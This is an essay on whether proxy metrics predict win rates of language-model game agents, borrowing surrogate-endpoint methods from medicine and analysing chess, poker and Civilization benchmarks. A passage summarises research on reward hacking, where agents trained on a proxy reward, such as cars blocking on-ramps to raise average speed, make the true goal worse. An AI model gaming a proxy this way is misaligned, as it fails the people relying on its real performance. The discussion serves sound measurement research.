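Analyzing models and game lengths separately still doesn't show what happens when a developer changes the agent. Medical researchers have studied a similar question for decades because the outcomes they care about take so long to measure. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of breast cancer trials in which it took about 13 years for 20% of the patients to die, but only about six for 20% to relapse or die. A trial that could use relapse or death as its outcome would take about half as long.

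A surrogate is a proxy whose changes under an intervention predict the changes in the outcome, which is a much stronger requirement than correlation. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a dangerous kind of irregular heartbeat. Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced arrhythmias, but trials after its approval found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the proxy and a better proxy goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

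Something similar could happen in AdvGameBench, where a plan that goes over budget forfeits the round. Suppose a model overspends in 20% of its rounds and wins 60% of the others, so its win rate is 0.8 × 60% = 48%. Its developers then instruct it to spend no more than half the budget. Its over-budget rate drops from 20% to zero, but its armies are now smaller and its win rate falls to 45%.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). The usual list of his criteria has four parts: the treatment affects the proxy, the treatment affects the outcome, the proxy is related to the outcome, and the proxy captures the whole effect of the treatment. The last is the demanding one. With *M* for the metric and *T* for the version of the agent, it requires

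$$P(\text{win} \mid M, T) = P(\text{win} \mid M)$$

Once we know the metric's value in a game, knowing which version of the agent played it shouldn't help us predict the result. The invented agent fails this test because, in rounds within budget, the old version wins 60% and the new one 45%.

But Prentice's test can give the wrong answer because the proxy and the outcome may share causes, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out. The test compares games that happen to have the same value of the metric, instead of fixing that value by experiment. For example, the old version may have stayed within budget mainly in the easier rounds, while the new one does so in all of them. Some of the gap between 60% and 45% would then be due to the difficulty of the rounds, not the smaller armies.

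Buyse and colleagues explain three ways in which a proxy can predict survival among patients but fail to predict the effect of a treatment. All three have counterparts in game agents:

- The treatment can affect survival directly, for example through lethal side effects. The smaller armies above are a side effect of this kind.
- Healthier patients tend to do better on both the proxy and survival, which creates a correlation even if the proxy has no effect on survival. General capability does the same across language models.
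- Doctors may react to the proxy. If they give stronger follow-up treatment to patients whose tumours remain, a drug that leaves more tumours behind may end up with the same survival rate. Similarly, if a harness includes a checker that repairs plans over budget, a change that makes the model overspend more may not cost it any games.

### Comparing changes with changes

The last of these can make even a proxy that really does affect survival look useless, so it is hard to settle the matter by reasoning about causes. The alternative is to collect many trials and check whether treatments with a larger effect on the proxy also had a larger effect on the outcome. Buyse and colleagues call this trial-level surrogacy, and contrast two proxies from breast cancer research:

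| Proxy | Outcome | Trials (patients) | Relation among patients | *R*² between treatment effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left in the tissue removed at surgery | Survival without relapse or similar events | 12 (11,955) | Event rate 56% lower in patients with no cancer left | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Survival without relapse | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | Correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

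Both proxies are strongly related to the outcome among patients. But only the second is useful for judging a new treatment, because *R*², the squared correlation between treatments' effects on the proxy and their effects on the outcome, is almost zero for the first. Buyse and colleagues quote Fleming and DeMets (1996) on this distinction: "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A doctor can still use the first proxy to tell a patient her prospects.

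For game agents, the equivalent of a trial is a comparison between an agent and a changed version of it. The change could be a new prompt, a different kind of memory, an extra tool or further training. For each change *e*, the researcher records how much the metric moved and how much the win rate moved, and fits a line:

$$\Delta W_e = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta M_e + \varepsilon_e$$

Each dot on the plot now represents a change to a model, instead of a model as in the usual plot. The slope β is the gain in win rate associated with a one-unit increase in the metric. The intercept α should be close to zero, because otherwise changes that don't affect the metric still tend to move the win rate. The scatter ε shows how far a single change can fall from the line. Comparing each agent with a version of itself also removes much of the problem with general capability.

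The Netflix and Zalando studies compared changes in this way, treating each customer experiment as one change. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses the results of such experiments to combine several metrics into one weighted proxy. *PROXIMA* (2026), a system for scoring proxies, rates a proxy as reliable if its effects correlate with the long-term effects, it leads to the same launch decision in most experiments, and both hold in every segment of users. For agents, the decision is whether to keep a change, and the segments could be models, opponents or games.

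The condition about segments matters because the same change can help one model and hurt another. In the Among Us study, Ahn and colleagues gave the crewmates a simpler memory and a longer-term planner. With GPT-4.1-mini playing all the roles, the imposters' win rate fell from 60% to 25%. With Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from 44% to 52%, although that rise could be luck with 48 games per setting.

They also varied four parts of the imposters' own harness and recorded how each change affected winning and deception. For memory, reflection and prompt style, the setting that won more also produced more kills without witnesses and more running away. For planning, the setting that won more produced more lying in meetings. This is close to the design above, but with only four changes. The effects on win rate were between 7 and 9 percentage points, each with a standard error of about 7 points, so even their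 direction is uncertain.

A convincing test needs more changes and more games. Suppose the true effects of the changes on win rate have a standard deviation of 5 points, around a win rate of 50%. As with models that differ by that much, 100 games per version give a reliability of 0.50, and 400 give 0.80. (If every change starts from the same original agent, luck in the original's results shifts all the dots equally and doesn't affect the correlation.) Thirty changes with 400 games each come to 12,000 games. An observed correlation of 0.8 would then have an interval from 0.62 to 0.90. That is a lot of games for Civilization, but Shadarevian and colleagues played more than three times as many with their card games.

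The researcher should again take the metric and the win rate from separate halves of the games, and should also vary the kinds of change. If all thirty changes are rewordings of a prompt, the researcher has little reason to expect the line to hold for an agent changed by new training.

A validated metric can become less predictive when conditions change. Buyse and colleagues describe how the time until a tumour grows was once an excellent surrogate for survival in advanced bowel cancer. The *R*² was 0.98 over ten trials, when patients whose first treatment failed had few other options. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after better follow-up treatments had arrived, the *R*² was 0.46. A metric for game agents could also become less predictive if newer models recover from mistakes that made earlier models lose. Language models change much faster than cancer treatments, so the validation would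 have to be repeated often.

### Kills and technology

Some metrics that sound like obvious parts of playing well have failed the simpler test of ranking a few agents in the right order. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini et al., 2026) compared three ways of controlling a team of two in a shooting game. A team wins by holding a marked zone for eight seconds in total, and loses half its progress whenever one of its players dies. The first system is a behaviour tree, a set of rules written by hand. In the second, the language model Gemma 3 27B chooses between four skills, such as fighting or retreating, that separate small networks have learned. The third, "flat RL", is a single network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to do everything. Each pair of systems played 1,000 rounds.

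| Controller | Kills per death | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Flat RL | 2.07 | 18.0% |
| Language model with learned skills | 0.90 | 56.7% |
| Behaviour tree | 0.41 | 61.9% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.98. Three agents provide only weak evidence of a general law, and are too few for Fisher's method to give a confidence interval, but the differences in win rate between Flat RL and the others are far too large to be due to chance. Flat RL fired the most shots and took the least damage. The behaviour tree's players died two and a half times for every kill but still won most often, presumably because they spent their time where points could be scored.

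A kill probably helps the team that makes it, since the enemy loses half of its progress. So a given team may well win more in the rounds where it kills more, even though the teams with more kills per death won less. If the developers of Flat RL had judged each new version by its kill/death ratio, they would have thought theirs was the best of the three agents.

The second case is from StarCraft II. Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, built an agent called HIMA, in which three small models trained on human games propose plans and a larger model combines them. They compared it with two earlier agents on four metrics from earlier work, against the game's "Harder" opponent:

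| Agent | Win rate | Technology rate (higher is meant to be better) | Resources spent before reaching the supply cap (lower is meant to be better) | Share of supply in use (higher is meant to be better) | Time at the supply cap (lower is meant to be better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft | 55% | 0.448 | 7,875 | 0.761 | 0.078 |
| EpicStar | 67% | 0.254 | 9,864 | 0.812 | 0.121 |
| HIMA | 92% | 0.223 | 15,525 | 0.833 | 0.055 |

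The technology rate, which is the share of available technologies that the agent completes, ranks the three agents in the reverse order of their win rates, and so does spending. Only the share of supply in use ranks them in the same order as win rate. Ahn, Kim and Choi explain that HIMA researches only the technologies it needs and prefers expensive units, which the spending metric counts as waste. Time at the supply cap can also be misleading, because an army that keeps fighting at full size isn't necessarily badly managed. Ahn, Kim and Choi therefore used win rate as their main criterion.

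One could fairly object that they explained the bad scores only after seeing them, and that an agent with a good technology rate would have been praised for it. But this objection also counts against the metrics. If a high or a low value can be a sign of good play, depending on the strategy, a developer can't tell from the metric alone whether to raise or lower it.

These three agents differ in their models, training and prompts, so the table doesn't show what would happen if HIMA researched more. But Ahn, Kim and Choi also tested at least nine versions of their own agent. For example, replacing one large trained model with three small specialised ones raised the win rate from 20% to 82% against the opponent two levels up. Their table of metrics covers only the final version. They could have computed the four metrics for all nine and made a small plot of changes in each metric against changes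 in win rate, without playing any more games.

### Making the metric a target

Developers who trust a metric will look for changes that raise it, and as a result its earlier relation to win rate may no longer hold.

Mild selection on a proxy can improve win rate. Suppose a developer writes 20 prompts whose true effects on win rate have a standard deviation of 5 points, and keeps the one with the best proxy score. If effects on the proxy and on win rate are normally distributed with a correlation of only 0.5, the chosen prompt's expected win rate will be about 4.7 points above the average prompt's. Choosing by true win rate would have gained about 9.3 points, twice as much, but the proxy may take far less than half the resources to measure.

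This calculation assumes that the relation between the proxy and winning stays the same for the most extreme prompts. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied what happens when it doesn't. They start from a base policy, some ordinary way of acting, and call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true goal in the situations the base policy encounters. They say reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

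Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When everybody drives normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway moved freely, which raised the average, while the cars on the ramps never finished their commutes. Human drivers rarely block on-ramps, so the designers could not have predicted this from the original correlation.

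The same thing happened in all five of the environments they tested. The table gives the true reward, where higher (less negative) is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy with a penalty for straying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
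| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column shows results with a penalty for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches. With this penalty, training on the proxy improved the true reward in every environment. However, the table shows the best of several penalty strengths, and finding the best one required measuring the true reward.

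Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how much can go wrong. Let *r* be the correlation under the base policy, Δ*M* the gain on the proxy, Δ*W* the gain on the true goal, and σ the standard deviation of each under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta W}{\sigma_W} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta M}{\sigma_M} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the old one's. It is calculated by dividing how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the old one, averaging this ratio over what the new policy does, and subtracting 1. Suppose that training raises the proxy by one standard deviation and that χ² is 4, so the average ratio is 5. With *r* = 0.95, the true goal must improve by at least 0.40 standard deviations. With *r* = 0.80, the bound is −0.25, so the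 true goal could get worse. A high correlation therefore provides some protection, but this shrinks and eventually disappears as the agent moves away from its original behaviour.

The −0.95 from AdvGameBench can't serve as *r* in this formula, because *r* is a correlation over the individual situations and actions of one policy, while the −0.95 is a correlation across the averages of twelve models. In principle, a researcher could measure the right *r* for a game agent by scoring every move on both the metric and the move's effect on the chance of winning. A chess program could supply the second score, but most games have no such program.

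Anyone who plans to train or select agents on a metric can test it more directly by adding to the plot some changes made only to improve the metric, by any available means. If those dots lie near the same line as the others, the metric can withstand some optimization. If the metric improves while the win rate falls, developers should use it to find faults and keep it out of training. The over-budget rate would probably fail this test, because an agent that buys one cheap soldier every round never overspends.

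## When a proxy can serve as a reference measure

A reference measure is a measure that people accept for a stated use in place of the criterion, or as the standard for checking other measures. The stated use matters because no measure is good enough for everything. A bathroom scale is fine for following a diet but not for weighing out medicine. A game metric has at least six possible uses, and they call for different evidence:

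| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Sorting models into tiers | Across a wide field, the metric rarely puts a strong model among the weak ones |
| Ranking close rivals | The metric's error, in points of win rate, is smaller than the gaps between the rivals |
| Diagnosing play | The metric correctly records the behaviour it names |
| Choosing between versions of one agent | Changes that raise the metric also raise the win rate |
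| Serving as a training target | The same holds for changes that push the metric as far as it will go |
| Checking other metrics | Researchers know the metric's own error, and it shares no ingredients with the metrics it checks |

A metric doesn't need to correlate with winning to be useful for diagnosis. *CivBench*, the Civilization VI benchmark by Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, includes two metrics intended only for diagnosis. One is the share of an agent's tool calls that check the overall situation, such as how close its rivals are to victory. The other is the share of its written plans that an agent carries out within ten turns, with half credit for partial success. The agents' instructions recommended checking everyone's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but the agents did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20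 turns before the end, and in eight of them the agent never checked during the last 20 turns.

A developer could respond by making the harness show this information automatically. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that more checking would have saved those games, and they point out that dropping a plan can be sensible when the situation changes. But they did have to show that their numbers matched the logs. A language model had sorted the plans into executed, partly executed and not executed, so one of the researchers independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the model on 92.

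### Estimating the winner in Civilization V

The most developed attempt at a reference measure for game agents is a different benchmark also called *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses an earlier game in the series, Civilization V. Eight players compete in each game, and a player can win by conquest (called Domination), science, culture or diplomacy. The language model reads a report each turn, chooses a type of victory to aim for, a technology and a policy, and sets 34 numerical priorities, such as how much to favour expansion. The game's built-in AI then moves the units and runs the cities.

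Win rate is very noisy in this setting because an average player wins only one game in eight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 28 games with each of its two harnesses. Over 28 games, an average player would win three or four, and its win rate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points around the expected 12.5%. Even over the 179 games that GLM-4.7 played, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

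Chen and colleagues trained seven estimators to predict each player's chance of winning from the state of the game on a single turn. They trained them on 551 games: 307 with seven language models, 194 in which the built-in AI played against itself, and 50 with a deliberately weakened version of that AI. One estimator uses only the running score that the game displays. The other six use 23 features of the position, including the score, the number of cities and how many technologies the player is behind the leader.

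The strategists' ratings start from each player's estimated chances of winning, averaged over a game with more weight on later turns, then divided by the strongest player's average. After an adjustment for each player's civilization, Bradley–Terry ratings are fitted to these standings, with the built-in AI set at 1500. The standings rank all eight players, so each game provides 28 pairwise comparisons. The result alone provides only seven, between the winner and each loser.

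### CivBench's three tests

The predictive test checks whether the estimators can pick out winners in games they didn't learn from. Its main statistic is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that an estimator gives a higher probability of winning to a random record of a player who went on to win than to a random record of one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Log loss, the other statistic in the table, averages the negative logarithm of the probability the estimator gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

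| Estimator | AUC | Log loss | AUC, split by type of game | Log loss, split by type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone | 0.500 | 0.377 | 0.500 | 0.377 |
| In-game score only | 0.825 | 0.291 | 0.813 | 0.297 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.280 | 0.828 | 0.290 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.856 | 0.270 | 0.840 | 0.282 |
| Neural network comparing all players | 0.865 | 0.260 | 0.844 | 0.278 |

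The in-game score alone achieves almost three-quarters of the best estimator's reduction in log loss, but it predicts well only when the game ends in a Domination victory. Players who win by science, culture or diplomacy often don't lead on score, so a benchmark that used the score would underrate agents that pursue those victories. Chen and colleagues found this failure, which isn't visible in the overall AUC of 0.825, by breaking the results down by type of victory.

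The last two columns come from a harder test, which separates games with language models from games without them so that the estimators are tested on a different kind of player from the ones in their training games. All of them do somewhat worse, and the best network's advantage over the plain score falls from 0.031 to 0.019 in log loss. Some of what the network learned was therefore specific to the players in its training games, and the estimators may also be less accurate on future models. The network still beats the score in this test.

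The construct test checks whether the estimators rely on sensible features. In the logistic regression, falling behind in technologies and policies lowers a player's chances, and a larger share of the total score raises them. But a larger share of the world's science output also appears to lower them, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overlap between the features. They also scrambled groups of features to see how much worse the network became. Growth, score and diplomatic influence mattered, but military features hardly did, even in games that ended in conquest. They argue that the score already reflects military strength and that a snapshot of one turn can't show how a campaign is going. Both explanations are plausible, but the test is hard to fail if odd results can be explained this easily. It is also much narrower than construct validity in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, which would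 require evidence from outside the game.

The convergent test compares the ratings that the seven estimators produce. The average rank correlation between the ratings is 0.925, or 0.916 with the harder split. This agreement shows that the ratings don't depend much on the choice of algorithm. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because all seven estimators were trained on the same winners and six of them used the same features. If an agent is good at something the features miss, such as a well-timed military campaign, all of the estimators will underrate it. Ratings based only on who won would be a more independent comparison, though a noisy one.

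The weakened version of the built-in AI provides some different evidence. It picks technologies and policies at random and ignores most of its strategic settings, so a valid measure should place it near the bottom. It was rated 1339, below every language model. This is an easy test, but Chen and colleagues knew the right answer in advance, which is rare in this field.

### Corrected winners and unstable ratings

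In 146 of the 551 games, the player with the highest average didn't win, for example because someone else won a surprise science victory. Chen and colleagues corrected the standings in these games to favour the actual winner. This is defensible for rating players, since a surprise win still counts. But it puts the outcome into the proxy, so using the corrected standings to show that the proxy agrees with winning would be circular (criterion contamination).

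They report that removing the correction leaves the first ten places unchanged, though some neighbours between 11th and 15th place swap within overlapping intervals. The ratings therefore depend little on the correction. Removing the adjustment for civilizations matters more, because it can move a strategist by two or three places.

The uncorrected standings also give a simple measure of how good the proxy is. The player with the highest average won 405 of the 551 games, or 74%, while a random guess would pick the winner 12.5% of the time. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because late turns get the most weight and the winner is often obvious by then.

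To find out how many games a rating takes to settle, Chen and colleagues took one strategist at a time, added its games in the order played, and recalculated its rating after each. Sonnet 4.5 with the simpler harness settled within about 20 games. Qwen-3.5 with the same harness won a rating near 1550 from a few strong early games, then fell to about 1450 after 20 games and ended around 1425. A player rated 125 points above its opponent has a 67% chance of winning, so the early rating was much too high. Some strategists needed 50 to 60 games.

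Such a curve must eventually flatten, because the sixtieth game can't move an average as much as the sixth. A flat curve shows that luck matters less, but the rating may still be wrong if the estimator is flawed. The check also gives reason to doubt the finer results. MiniMax-M2.5 reportedly beats the built-in AI by a wide margin when it mainly pursues diplomacy, but this result comes from 15 games, and the paper gives the rating as 1713 in one place and about 1660 in another.

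On this evidence, CivBench can sort strategists into broad tiers. It can't rank the leaders, since four strategists rated between 1491 and 1503 are statistically indistinguishable from the built-in AI at 1500. It might also help developers choose a harness. For example, giving each model summaries written by a weaker model raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points and Qwen-3.5's by 75, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 99. But we still lack evidence that these rating changes match changes in win rates.

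Using the estimates as a training target would be riskier because an agent could raise its estimated chances by collecting technologies and cities without ever completing a victory. Chen and colleagues note that the game-playing systems AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used learned estimates of this kind in training. But such systems keep updating the estimator on the agent's latest games, while CivBench's estimators stay fixed. The estimators are also a poor standard for checking some other metrics. For example, a metric of technological progress would agree with the estimators partly because they also count technologies.

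### Chess moves judged by an engine

CivBench's estimators learn what a good position looks like from the results of the games in the study. In some games, researchers can take the standard from outside. *LLM CHESS* uses Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, to judge each move. Stockfish expresses a player's advantage *c* in hundredths of a pawn, and a formula from the chess site Lichess converts this into a chance of winning:

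$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

A move is a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, a mistake if it lowers it by 20 to 30, and an inaccuracy if it lowers it by 10 to 20. Losing a rook (worth about five pawns) in an equal position is a blunder because the chance of winning falls from 50% to 14%, but losing one when ten pawns ahead is only an inaccuracy because the chance falls from 98% to 86%.

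Blunder rate, as judged by Stockfish, has two big advantages as a proxy. Each game yields dozens of judgements, and Stockfish's evaluation of a move doesn't depend on whether the opponent noticed the error. But a much lower blunder rate doesn't always lead to much better results. Against an opponent that moves at random, OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, blundered on 11.2% of its moves. When the prompt also listed the previous moves of the game, the rate fell to 1.6%, but the model's score, counting a draw as half a win, rose only from 73.3% to 76.7%.

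With 30 games in each condition, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6 points, so the real gain could be larger or zero. There is also good reason to expect a small gain, because this model's problem was finishing games and a random opponent rarely punishes blunders. In a larger set of 74 games against the random player, the model lost only once but drew 41 times, and in 21 of those draws it ran out of moves before delivering checkmate. Against a competent opponent, the same improvement in move quality would probably raise the score much more.

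The blunder rate also doesn't count failures other than bad moves. Among models without special training in reasoning, 72% of games against the random player ended because the model broke the rules of the interface, for example by repeatedly proposing illegal moves. A model could play excellent chess and then forfeit this way. The blunder rate is a reasonable measure of chess skill, but measuring whether an agent can finish a game also requires counting forfeits.

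Outside opponents can also anchor the criterion. *LLM CHESS* had its strongest models play a chess engine at several levels, each with an estimated Chess.com rating, and rated o3 (at low reasoning effort) at 758. But that rating doesn't fit o3's results well. By the rating formula, o3 should have scored about 94% against the weakest level and 46% against the fifth, but it scored 82% and 72%. One likely reason is that games in which OpenAI's server timed out counted as losses, which would lower o3's score even against very weak opponents.

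### Optimal actions in poker

No engine can judge a poker move without considering how people bluff, but many situations have a game-theoretically optimal strategy, which no opponent can exploit. In *POKERBENCH*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 situations for which programs had calculated the optimal action, and measured how often language models chose it. They kept only situations with one clearly preferred action. They also balanced the sample across actions, because a model that always folded would otherwise have been right almost 90% of the time.

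Models with different scores played each other as a check on the proxy. Three of the players were snapshots of Llama-3-8B after 800, 1,600 and 5,000 steps of training on similar situations. The fourth was GPT-4, which had no such training.

| Player | Optimal action (%) | Optimal action and bet size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 800 steps | 61.3 | 58.6 |
| Llama, 1,600 steps | 69.6 | 66.0 |
| Llama, 5,000 steps | 80.6 | 78.3 |
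| GPT-4 | 65.5 | 53.6 |

Each pair of the three snapshots played 50,000 hands, and the snapshot with the higher score won every match. The 5,000-step snapshot beat the 1,600-step snapshot by 25 big blinds per 100 hands and the 800-step snapshot by 51, and the 1,600-step snapshot beat the 800-step snapshot by 35. For scale, good human players win about 4 big blinds per 100 hands. But GPT-4, which had a much lower score than the 5,000-step snapshot, beat it by 22 big blinds per 100 hands.

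This upset may be luck, because the match against GPT-4 lasted only 1,000 hands. If results over 100 hands have a standard deviation of 100 big blinds, the standard error of the average result per 100 hands is about 32 big blinds after 1,000 hands and 4.5 after 50,000. The results among the three snapshots are therefore reliable, but the one against GPT-4 could easily reverse.

Zhuang and colleagues found a plausible cause in the records, though. GPT-4 made a type of bet that optimal players rarely make in 15 of 60 opportunities. It won all 15 hands because the Llama model had been trained on optimal play and had rarely encountered such a bet. They compare this to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player always picks rock and the other picks rock half the time and scissors half the time. The second player never beats the first but is closer to optimal, because the best possible opponent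 would beat the second player only half the time and the first every time.

Higher scores went with more wins among three versions of one model, which had similar habits, but not when the comparison included a model with different habits. The result for the three versions supports using the score to track the progress of a training run, which is what Zhuang and colleagues mainly wanted it for. It is much weaker support for ranking models from different companies.

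Two features of the benchmark probably make the problem worse. Its situations come from tables with six players, while the test matches had two. Good players enter far more pots against one opponent than against five. The score also counts every wrong action equally, whether it loses a fraction of a chip or the whole stack. A version that recorded the expected loss from each action, as the chess measure does, would probably predict results better.

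### When a proxy beats a noisy win rate

A proxy with some error can still be a better measure of skill than a win rate from a few games. Suppose that skill means an agent's true win rate against a given set of opponents, and let ρ be the metric's correlation with it. A win rate from *N* games correlates with the true win rate at the square root of its reliability. Setting the two correlations equal gives the number of games that the metric is worth:

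$$N^{*} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^2} \times \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where *p* is the typical win rate and σ is the standard deviation of the true win rates. With a typical win rate of 50% and a standard deviation of 15 points:

| Correlation with true win rate | Equivalent number of games |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 47 |
| 0.95 | 103 |

If a developer can run only 20 games per model, a metric with a correlation of 0.9 measures skill better than the win rate does. With 100 games, the win rate is better. This also holds when the models are closer in skill, as long as the metric's errors stay the same size. If the standard deviation of the models' true win rates falls from 15 points to 5, the correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.57, but the win rate becomes less reliable too, and the metric is still as accurate as a win rate measured over 47 games.

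Whether a proxy saves enough money to be worthwhile depends on the game. A single run of Civilization VI costs between $31 and $229, according to Andrews and colleagues, so 47 runs would cost about $1,500 to $10,800 per model. In a quick card game, 47 matches cost very little, so a proxy needs a justification other than cost.

A researcher can't estimate ρ from the same few noisy games that made the proxy attractive. They have to play many games with at least some models, or have an outside reason to trust the metric, as chess engines provide. Scoring more moves doesn't remove a proxy's systematic errors, such as the Llama model's trouble with unusual bets, which would remain after a million test situations. Playing more games does reduce the luck in a win rate.

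An anchored proxy may also be the better measure when skill means more than beating the opponents at hand. GPT-4's win over the Llama model doesn't show that it would do better against an expert, who would exploit its unusual bets. Agreement with optimal play is arguably more relevant than one match for judging which player would lose less to the strongest possible opponent, though the match is still needed to determine which of the two wins it.

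### Thresholds from medicine

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) has proposed correlation thresholds for deciding whether a medical surrogate is a good enough proxy. Its *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) treats a correlation of at least 0.85 as high and one of 0.7 or less as low. If the validation study is highly reliable, a high correlation proves that the surrogate is valid, a low one proves that it isn't, and anything in between leaves the question open. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, write that no other European body of this kind has numerical thresholds.

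A reader might compare these numbers with the −0.95 from AdvGameBench and conclude that the over-budget rate passes. There are several reasons why it doesn't:

- The thresholds apply to correlations between the effects of treatments. These correspond to the effects of changes to an agent, while the −0.95 is a correlation across models. Even in medicine, *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* applied the same cut-offs to correlations across patients but noted that nobody had formally established them for that purpose.
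- The rule uses the confidence interval. As *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* explains, the lower limit has to exceed 0.85. The interval around −0.95 with twelve models reaches −0.83, so the over-budget rate would land in the middle category even if the thresholds applied to it. A study of 30 changes would need an observed correlation of about 0.93, and a study of twelve would need 0.96.
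- A surrogate that works for one disease or type of treatment may fail for another, and IQWiG warns against assuming otherwise. The same caution applies to different kinds of change to an agent.
- The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. A health system that pays for a useless cancer drug harms patients, while a developer who keeps a useless prompt can remove it the next day.

The thresholds aren't well justified in medicine either. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, a review of how regulators use surrogates, calls them arbitrary, and IQWiG itself writes that no threshold is generally accepted as proof of validity. IQWiG reviewed 15 publications on colon cancer and six on breast cancer, and none consistently met recognized quality standards.

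The standard is also hard to reach. Buch and Schönstein, of the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, simulated validation studies in which the true correlation was 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each and fairly strong treatment effects, the surrogate passed even the more lenient of IQWiG's two methods only about 40% of the time. Game researchers have an advantage here, because testing thirty prompts is easier than running thirty clinical trials.

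That more lenient method is more useful for games than the cut-offs are. It uses the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on the outcome. Suppose that, across 30 changes to an agent, each point gained on a metric goes with half a point of win rate, and that a prediction for a new change has a margin of 8.5 points either way. A change that raises the metric by 10 points has a predicted gain of 5 points in win rate, but the true effect could be anywhere from −3.5 to +13.5. The threshold is 17 points, because the metric must rise by more than that to predict a gain with reasonable confidence. A developer can use this threshold directly, even when the correlation is mediocre. To allow for noise in the metric, IQWiG requires the lower confidence limit of the effect on the surrogate to exceed the threshold.

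### A validation protocol

The following steps start with the tests that need the fewest resources, so that a researcher can drop a bad metric early. Researchers can skip steps 5 to 7 for a diagnostic metric if its designers make no claim about winning, and can skip step 7 for a metric that only sorts models into tiers.

1. State the use and the error it can tolerate. "A measure of planning" is too vague to test. "Choosing between prompts for one agent, with at most one wrong choice in ten when the true win rates differ by 5 points" is specific enough to fail.

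2. Fix the analysis before computing any correlation. This includes the metric's formula, the harness, the opponents, the choice of coefficient, and the treatment of draws, forfeits and unreadable answers. It should also include the result that would count as failure.

3. Separate the games, so that the metric and the win rate come from different halves, and remove any part of the link that exists by definition. For the Civilization V estimators, this means using the standings without the correction for the actual winner.

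4. Report intervals and leave-one-out results. Drop each model in turn, then each company, and give the typical prediction error in points of win rate. If the interval includes values that would be too low for the stated use, the study hasn't validated the metric, however high the coefficient is.

5. Beat a general-capability baseline. Predict each left-out model's win rate from a public leaderboard alone, and then from the leaderboard and the metric together. The metric should make the error clearly smaller. This takes a decent number of models. *LLM CHESS* found a correlation of 0.69 between its chess ratings and a coding benchmark, but with seven models the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.95, so the baseline could be useless or nearly perfect.

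6. Test on new models. Keep the formula and the fitted line as they are, and publish predictions for models that came out after the metric did. Then play the games. Models from other companies are especially valuable here, since GPT-4 was the player that broke the pattern in the poker study.

7. Test under changes. Make many different changes to an agent and compare the movement in the metric with the movement in win rate. The Civilization V data already allow a small trial, because all seven models played with both harnesses. Seven changes are few, and the correlation would have to reach 0.75 to be significant, but the comparison needs no new games. If the metric is to become a training target, include changes made only to raise it.

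8. Set a date for revalidation. IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025) states that the institute usually reviews its methods every year, which is a reasonable minimum for a game metric too. A new generation of models or a new harness should also trigger a check, as should a metric on which most models have reached the best possible score. A simple rule is to compare the next ten models with their 95% prediction intervals. If the metric still works, three or more of the ten will fall outside only about 1% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to stop using it until someone has repeated the validation.
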